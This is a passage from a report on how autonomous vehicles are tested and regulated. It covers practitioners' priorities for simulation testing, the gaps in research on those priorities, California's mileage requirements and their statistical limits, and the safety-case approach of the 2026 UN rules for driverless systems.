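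In industry, the carmaker already uses subset simulation, and Torc has at least tried learned importance sampling, in the truck-planner study. But when the carmaker's staff rated 12 open problems, the top two were about issues other than sampling: how testing has to change for end-to-end systems, and how to argue that the testing of such a system is complete. Both scored 4.4 out of 5, just ahead of how to show that a simulator is credible, which scored 4.2.

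Research does not match these priorities well. Of the nearly 1,400 papers searched for the review, 17 dealt directly with the two top problems. Sixteen were about generating dangerous scenarios, and only one was about completeness. Its method learns from recorded traffic how the features of a scenario vary together, and generates plausible variations. The practitioners liked it but still didn't know what coverage to aim for, how much they could realistically achieve, or how coverage relates to safety.

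Several practical obstacles prevent the use of the other methods. Many of the company's test scenarios are recordings that its tools cannot freely alter, so a search program has little to vary. Methods that chain several generators are hard to fit into existing software. The practitioners also found some scenarios produced by reinforcement learning hard to interpret and doubted that they were realistic.

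They were more enthusiastic about tests at the edge of what a car can physically manage, such as a conflict it can avoid only by braking immediately. Two software versions that both handle easy traffic often perform differently in these tests. They also valued a study in which a printed pattern on a pedestrian's clothes made a driving system behave unsafely, because they had seen clothing colours hide pedestrians from their own systems. But they questioned whether a real camera could ever produce the pixel changes used in another study. They wanted a common framework for comparing all these methods, which would help because most studies use their own simulator, driving system and definition of failure.

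### What regulators require

California is one of the places that require a fixed amount of driving. Under rules the state approved in April 2026, a manufacturer must test light vehicles for 50,000 miles with a safety driver and then 50,000 miles without one before it can apply to deploy them. For heavy vehicles, each phase takes 500,000 miles (Fredly, 2026, *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*).

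Driving 50,000 miles without an injury crash shows only that the injury crash rate is below 60 per million miles, which is 16 times Waymo's figure for human drivers. Driving the same distance without a death shows only that the death rate is below about 5,000 times the national rate. A 50,000-mile requirement can therefore identify a car that is plainly not ready, but it can't show that a car is as safe as a human driver.

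The United Nations' vehicle regulation forum adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems on June 24, 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers must present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that their systems pose no unreasonable risk on the road.

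According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the evidence in the technical regulation includes simulation, track tests, road tests and monitoring after deployment. The manufacturer also needs an audited system for managing safety throughout the product's life, and must show that its test environments, including simulators, are credible, as UN News (2026) reports. The credibility requirement applies directly to failure estimates made in simulation.

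The law firm Sidley notes in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that the draft set no single performance threshold. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's co-chair of the drafting group told the forum that the drafts rely more on the safety case and monitoring than on pass/fail tests. None of these accounts lists a maximum failure probability or a formal proof among the requirements. A manufacturer could include either in its safety case, and the assessor would then have to judge the disturbance model or the assumptions behind the proof.

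This flexibility avoids a fixed limit on deaths per mile, which would be impossible to check before deployment, and a compulsory proof, which would favour properties that are easy to state over those that matter most on the road. But it also means that two assessors could reasonably disagree about the same evidence. The motoring federation FIA welcomed the rules in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), but called them a beginning, not "the definitive validation of this technology".

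California officials must make a similar judgement about Waymo's freeway restriction. It stays in place until Waymo demonstrates to the DMV that its corrective action works. In its public statement, the department did not specify how many closures the cars must handle correctly first.
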